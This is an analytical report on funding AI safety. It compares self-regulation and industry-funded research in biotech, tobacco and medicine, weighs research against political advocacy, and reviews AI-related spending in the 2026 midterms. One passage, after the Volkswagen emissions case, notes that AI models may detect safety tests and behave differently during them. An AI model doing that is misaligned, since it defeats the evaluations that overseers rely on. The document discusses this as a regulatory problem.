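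In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried about creating a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new toxins or inserting genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied, although nobody had been hurt and no law required them to stop.

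In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to end the pause but match precautions to the estimated danger. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Lawyers warned the scientists that they could be sued if anyone fell ill, which encouraged agreement. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the principles into detailed guidelines, which bound only institutions that took its money. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone else but passed none, and the NIH relaxed its rules over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

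Self-restraint worked here largely because few laboratories could do the experiments and most of them depended on public grants. The NIH could therefore enforce its guidelines without a new law, and in 1981 it withdrew funding from Martin Cline, a researcher who had tried the technique on patients abroad without approval. Scientists who paused briefly lost some prestige but no customers or investors, and their competitors had agreed to the same pause. Without the NIH, the agreement would probably have weakened once the first laboratory broke it.

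This arrangement had limits. The guidelines did not bind Genentech, which started in 1976 and was the first big company in the field, although companies mostly followed them voluntarily. The organisers of Asilomar had also left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then secretly starting to apply genetic engineering to weapons, and an American research agency could not stop that work by withholding grants.

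AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 and endorsed 23 principles, including one that developers should not race each other by cutting corners on safety. No funder made its money conditional on following them. Berg wrote in 2008 that once company scientists dominate a field, it is too late to repeat what the biologists did.

### When the regulated industry pays

By 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. Britain's Medical Research Council had paid for one of the most important, and the American Cancer Society, a charity, was paying for others. In January 1954 the main American tobacco companies jointly promised in more than 400 newspapers to fund independent research into smoking and health. The research council they set up spent roughly $300 million before a legal settlement with the states closed it in the late 1990s.

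Much of this money went to respectable scientists, and some of their work was good. But most of the research concerned the general biology of disease rather than whether cigarettes caused cancer, and company lawyers selected some projects for their value in court. The programme let the industry keep saying that the question needed more study. "Doubt is our product," an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

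The funding affected conclusions as well as topics. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of secondhand smoke. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that the smoke was not harmful, compared with only 10 of the other 75.

Research on the harm of smoking came long before strong regulation. American packets carried warnings from 1966, but the Food and Drug Administration gained the power to regulate cigarettes only in 2009. Nobody can say how much earlier strong regulation would have come without the tobacco industry's research programme, because opposition from smokers and tobacco farmers and governments' interest in tax revenue also delayed it. Still, the case shows that a large research budget can delay a law when its funders benefit from uncertainty.

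Medicine is a fairer test, because drug companies have to produce evidence and much of it is sound. In 2017 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, published Andreas Lundh and colleagues' analysis of 75 papers on how sponsorship affects results. Manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 27% more likely than independent ones to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

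Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, so poor methods did not explain the gap. A sponsor can still get a better result by comparing its drug with a low dose of a rival's drug or by leaving disappointing trials unpublished.

The Cochrane figures don't prove that sponsorship caused the difference, because companies may mainly sponsor trials of products they have good reason to think will work. The results on side effects were too uncertain to support a conclusion. But companies' choice of products doesn't easily explain the findings of a 2006 review of trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the company-sponsored trials, and the drugs can't all be better than each other.

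Governments let drug companies keep doing research, but made them run trials before selling a drug, register many of those trials in advance and submit the data to officials. The companies still pay for the trials, but have less freedom to choose what to test or to hide the results. AI legislation could set similar requirements for safety tests.

### How frontier AI compares

In these cases, people who did not sell the product usually discovered the harm, and companies developed a remedy when they expected a law to require it. Recombinant DNA is an exception, because scientists restricted their own research before any harm had occurred or any statute had passed. Tobacco is another, because the companies used research to delay legislation.

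| | Main producers | Who mostly paid to study the harm | Was there an agreed measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Fewer than six large companies | Governments, with some industry money | Yes, tonnes produced |
| Car exhaust | A few large carmakers | Universities and public agencies, then also carmakers | Yes, grams per mile |
| Recombinant DNA | Academic laboratories | Governments | No, experts estimated the danger |
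| Cigarettes | A few large companies | Governments and charities | Yes, rates of disease |
| Medicines | Many companies | Manufacturers, under official rules | Yes, effects on patients |
| Frontier AI | A few large companies | AI companies and donors, with some government money | For some kinds of misuse, but not for loss of control |

Frontier AI resembles CFCs in having few producers. A law that binds a few rich companies can redirect budgets much larger than any donor's. If a company that spends $50 billion a year on computing moved 1% of that to safety to meet a legal standard, it would be $500 million, more than a quarter of what the main AI safety donors expect to give in 2026. Maxwell and Briscoe also recommend looking for alliances of "the green and the greedy", in which one company expects to gain from rules that its rivals oppose. Anthropic may be in DuPont's position, but its self-interest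 would not make sound rules worse for the public.

But DuPont already had a substitute for CFCs in view. AI companies have something comparable for misuse in the filters that block help with weapons. Legislators could require a filter to withstand a set number of hours of expert attack, raise the number every year and let companies work out how to comply, which would be close to the Clean Air Act. No company has a method for preventing loss of control that needs only an incentive to finish, so requiring proven alignment by a fixed date would be more like California's 1990 requirement for electric cars.

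A precise limit can fail if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators had set the limit years earlier, but their tests missed the cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University, funded by a nonprofit that foundations support, exposed the difference between test and road emissions by measuring exhaust while they drove the cars. AI models pose the same problem if they detect a safety test and behave differently during it, though their developers may not have intended this.

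Frontier AI research is funded more like tobacco and medical research than like recombinant DNA research. The companies that sell the product pay for much of the safety research, and some of the largest donors own shares in those companies. The comparison with tobacco would be unfair if it implied bad faith, since AI companies have published evidence against their own products. But the medical trials suggest that even competent research tends to favour whoever pays for it. Public agencies also can't restrain the leading developers by threatening to withdraw grants, because those developers don't depend on grants.

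One part of the biologists' method could still work for AI. The 1976 NIH guidelines set the level of laboratory containment according to experts' best guess at the danger, and relaxed the requirements as evidence came in. They did not require proof that an experiment was safe, which nobody could have given at the time. A law could likewise require tighter containment for more capable AI systems before anyone can measure their aims. Officials would have to enforce it through inspections and the power to stop a project, which the NIH hadn't needed because it funded the research.

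## Whether donors should pay for research or for political advocacy

Chemical companies and carmakers developed cleaner products when they expected a law, but somebody first had to persuade legislators to pass one. That work is political advocacy, which includes lobbying officials, drafting bills, campaigning in public and helping candidates win elections. A donor with $10,000 or a year of work to give has to decide whether advocacy or research would do more to reduce the risks of AI.

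### Three researchers for every advocate

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small AI policy group in Washington, estimated that three people were researching American AI governance for every one advocating for it. Dickens cites the figure to argue for more advocacy. Green-Lowe used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to sort staff by job title, so a policy analyst counted as a researcher and a communications director as an advocate. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 to one. If the researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as good at it as professionals, the ratio would still be almost three to one.

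Green-Lowe did not publish the list of names, but he says it took a few hours to compile from public sources and that others could easily repeat the count. He had a stake in the result, since most of the field's large donors had declined to fund his group. He also left out technical researchers, so the ratio can't show whether alignment research has too many people.

He calls the ratio backwards because governance research reduces risk mainly by making advocates more effective. A researcher whose work makes every advocate 1% more effective is worth about half an extra advocate when there are 56 advocates, and two when there are 200. At present, a new researcher would have to make every advocate about 1.8% more effective to be worth as much as one more advocate.

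Green-Lowe describes the movement's influence as roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. If each rose in proportion to the number of people working on it, influence would be greatest with equal numbers of researchers and advocates. Moving about 73 of the 258 people from research to advocacy would then increase influence by 48%. This supports moving people, but not his claim that advocates should outnumber researchers.

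*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* similarly argues that good safety practices already exist but nobody enforces them because few influential people believe in the danger. It estimates that serious regulation, even in one country, would probably remove most of the risk. That is plausible for misuse, since regulators could require filters and security that some companies already have. It is less plausible for loss of control, unless the regulation stops development, because nobody yet knows which safeguard to enforce.

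### Dickens on neglected work

Dickens extends the argument to technical research. AI companies fund much of that research, while in his view their political spending mostly opposes regulation. Many grantmakers also look for overlooked technical projects. He therefore expects an extra dollar to achieve more if it goes to advocacy.

Dickens admits that he made no serious attempt to measure how much money goes to research and how much to advocacy. He spent three months on the whole review and has no background in policy. His claim that advocacy is neglected is therefore an informed impression, though it agrees with Green-Lowe's count.

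He also thinks there is too little time for researchers to spend 10 or 20 years reaching a consensus on policy before advocates promote it, as usually happens. He thinks alignment research and regulation will each probably fail, but he is more hopeful about regulation because the public supports it and only a veto stopped California's SB 1047. Events since he wrote have mostly supported his case. California passed a weaker law, and voters elected a Congress more favourable to regulation, which he had thought quite likely.

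In 2024 Dickens tried to estimate whether donations to research or to policy were more cost-effective. He compared a donation to a vote, which changes the result only if the other votes are tied. If alignment costs $10 billion to solve and donors are about to spend almost exactly that, a little more money could be decisive. His median guesses, both very unsure, were that it would cost $100 billion and that people would spend $1 billion. With those guesses, policy was about three times as cost-effective as research. Slightly more pessimistic guesses made it over 1,000 times as cost-effective, but research was more cost-effective if there was a nearly even chance of solving alignment without government help.

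A result that varies this much mostly reflects the guesses behind it, and Dickens acknowledged that he had chosen policy before building the model. The model also treats alignment as a single problem that researchers either solve or don't. A better filter against weapons requests reduces the risk of misuse even if nobody solves alignment, so the model undervalues that kind of research.

### The argument over lobbying money

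In 2026 some advocates urged donors to stop funding AI safety research and fund lobbying groups instead. They pointed out that the AI industry had spent over $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had spent $310,000. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because it compares a whole industry with one group, and companies also lobby about matters such as government contracts and chip exports. But even ten groups spending $310,000 each would have spent only about 3% as much as the industry.

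American tax law helps to explain why lobbying groups get so little. Donors can deduct gifts to charities, which may do only limited lobbying, but not gifts to the nonprofits that may lobby freely. For someone who earns $5 million, a $1 million gift to a charity costs about $659,000 after tax. A lobbying group would receive just $659,000 at the same cost to the donor, so it has to do about 1.5 times as much good with each dollar to match the charity. Private foundations face heavier restrictions than individuals, and most of the field's money comes through a few institutions.

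Dickens replied that a group's legal form matters less than what it does, since several charities also advocate and are short of money. Another reader pointed out that a search of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants had found only three for policy out of 158 because it relied on the word "policy", and named five more policy grants of over $1 million each. A third reader, with five or six years of lobbying experience, had looked for a job in AI safety for months and found almost none to apply for. That is one person's experience in Britain, but it suggests that advocacy may have a greater shortage of paid jobs than of people.

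### Why some funders prefer research

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), said in 2021 that he was cautious about supporting policies because there was no consensus on how governments should respond to advanced AI, or even on whether speeding it up would be good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively supported some policies. His earlier caution is still a reason to prefer research when a donor can't tell a good bill from a bad one, because a bad law can remain in force for decades, while a failed research project usually wastes only the grant.

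Dickens is less worried, because legislatures can amend a weak law. He looked briefly at historical cases and thinks weak regulation leads to strong regulation more often than it exhausts the will to regulate, though he found examples of both.

Advocates also face opponents who spend money to defeat them, whereas hardly anyone pays to undo a discovery about alignment. If every $1 million spent supporting a bill leads opponents to spend another $1 million against it, both sides can spend heavily and change little. A new president can also revoke a policy, as happened with Biden's executive order on AI, but a published discovery remains available after an election.

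Advocacy can also backfire. Dickens thinks that much early advocacy about AI risk did, because telling people how important AI would be encouraged some of them to build it. Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky, who spent years warning about AI, with an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Dickens advises advocates to stress AI's dangers rather than its importance. He is somewhat reassured by studies in which peaceful protests increased public support for their cause, and infers that milder advocacy is unlikely to do harm. But he concedes that he has no direct evidence for this, and that people he respects expect advocacy to backfire by default.

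Political advocacy also risks making AI safety the cause of one party. Funders that avoid politics protect themselves from this, but they leave the work to donors who care less about reputation. Benjamin Todd wrote in early 2025 that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, which is unlikely to have helped win Republican votes for a bill.

### What campaign money bought in 2026

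The American midterm elections in November 2026 were the first in which both sides of the AI debate spent heavily. Most of the money went through super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts the total at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that another tracker counts $79 million across 68 seats.

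| Groups | Main backers | Record in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Lost all three of its main competitive races; won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

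The groups that wanted regulation outspent their opponents by about 60% in these races, which weakens the claim that all political work on AI safety is short of money. The totals leave out state elections, for which Meta alone had planned to spend $65 million. The safety groups also depend heavily on continued funding from Anthropic.

A group's success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because groups can back candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

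Party explains most of the results in the table. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, and nine of the ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. Gage warns that this makes it hard to separate the effect of the money from the swing to the Democrats. The clearest example is Florida's 25th district, where Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First's network. The swing can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in California whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, but a single race proves little.

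A primary is a better test because all the candidates belong to one party. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in New York City. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) described it as the only race so far in which the two camps had opposed each other. The safety groups lost despite spending almost twice as much, but the industry didn't get an opponent of regulation either, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also cautioned against reading the result as a victory for industry money.

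Campaign money can also work by frightening legislators who are not on the ballot that year. White thinks much of the crypto groups' power in Congress came from their reputation for winning, which has now suffered. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the AI industry's groups too. If so, the safety groups' spending may make future laws easier to pass, even where it didn't change who won. But Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it will return in 2028.

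### How much AI had to do with the result

Hashim argues that AI did not decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Two days later, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, added that AI was probably connected to issues that did, such as the economy and anger about corruption. Others give AI a larger role. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centres helped Democrats win, and Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counts AI and data centres among the biggest losers of the night. *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the journalist Casey Newton thinks voters mainly punished Republicans over prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran, but that discontent with the administration's support for the AI industry also mattered.

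The polling fits all of these views. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters could name several factors, and *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more of them cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating data centres and AI safety as one issue. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but someone who votes against one may be worried about electricity bills or noise and have no opinion on losing control of AI. Such voters could help elect legislators who support frontier AI rules, but they could also be satisfied with a local ban that leaves companies free to build the same model elsewhere.

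The election made federal legislation more likely, whatever caused the result. Hashim expects a bill with tough standards and mandatory testing to pass early in 2027, and thinks even President Trump might sign it. If a bill is likely to pass anyway, money spent on getting Congress to act adds little. Donors have a better chance of influencing what the bill says, such as who chooses the evaluators and whether it overrides state rules. Irwin and colleagues expect the Democrats to divide over AI, so drafting and lobbying may now be worth more than more campaign advertising.

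Nobody can calculate how much risk a dollar of advocacy removes, but donors can estimate how much it would have to achieve to match a dollar of research. Suppose that each doubling of the $1.85 billion that the main donors expect to give in 2026 would lower the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, and that a strong law would lower it by one. Then $1 million for advocacy would match $1 million for research if it raised the law's chance of passing by about 0.16 points. The $44.4 million that safety groups spent on the midterms would have had to raise that chance by about seven points. An increase of that size is possible, but it would be too small to detect after a single election.

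### Where research and advocacy compete

Research and advocacy both need people who understand AI and can explain it clearly. Green-Lowe wants many governance researchers to retrain as advocates, but people who are good at one job may be bad at the other, since a lobbyist spends much of the day meeting strangers and a researcher may spend weeks alone with a problem. Research also loses less when a policy analyst moves into lobbying than when one of the few people who can design a test for deception does, so his argument is stronger for governance research than for technical work.

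Research and political advocacy can also conflict when the research depends on access to companies. Anthropic lets METR's staff work inside the company, and it might not if METR campaigned to shut frontier companies down. This is a reason for separate organisations to do research and advocacy. Advocates can depend on a company as well. Public First would find it awkward to support a halt that Anthropic opposed, and other companies can dismiss its proposals as Anthropic's.

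Advocates still need researchers to supply the tests that laws require and the evidence that wins votes. Companies may not use a costly safeguard until a law requires it, so researchers need advocates too. A donor who pays for a new test and for someone to write it into a bill may therefore achieve more than one who pays for two tests.

### Laws that pay for research

Even a donor who thinks only research can make AI safe may do best to pay for advocacy, because a law could raise far more money for research than the donor has. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, calls for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A law could make this compulsory for companies. A company with a $30 billion annual AI research budget would then have to spend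 at least $10 billion of it on safety and ethical use, more than five times what the main donors expect to give in 2026.

Donors could also campaign for the tax on AI chips that Jones suggested. If companies bought $300 billion of chips a year, a 1% tax would raise $3 billion a year for safety research. Suppose a $50 million campaign had a 5% chance of winning such a tax, and the tax lasted five years. On average, the campaign would raise $750 million, or 15 times its cost. The 5% is a guess, but the campaign would raise more than it cost as long as the chance was above about 0.3%.

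If a company has to spend a third of its budget on safety, it will count as much of its existing work as it can as safety work, including work that mainly makes its models more useful. It could also choose harmless topics, as the tobacco industry's research council often did. Officials would have to define safety research precisely enough to prevent this, and Gan's work on dividing computing power suggests they would struggle to check compliance.

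A chip tax is easier to enforce because officials only have to count sales. Independent panels could award the money. But the tax could raise money faster than the field could train people to use it. The safety budget would also grow with the industry, which would help research keep up with the danger but give researchers funded by the tax a reason to want chip sales to keep rising.
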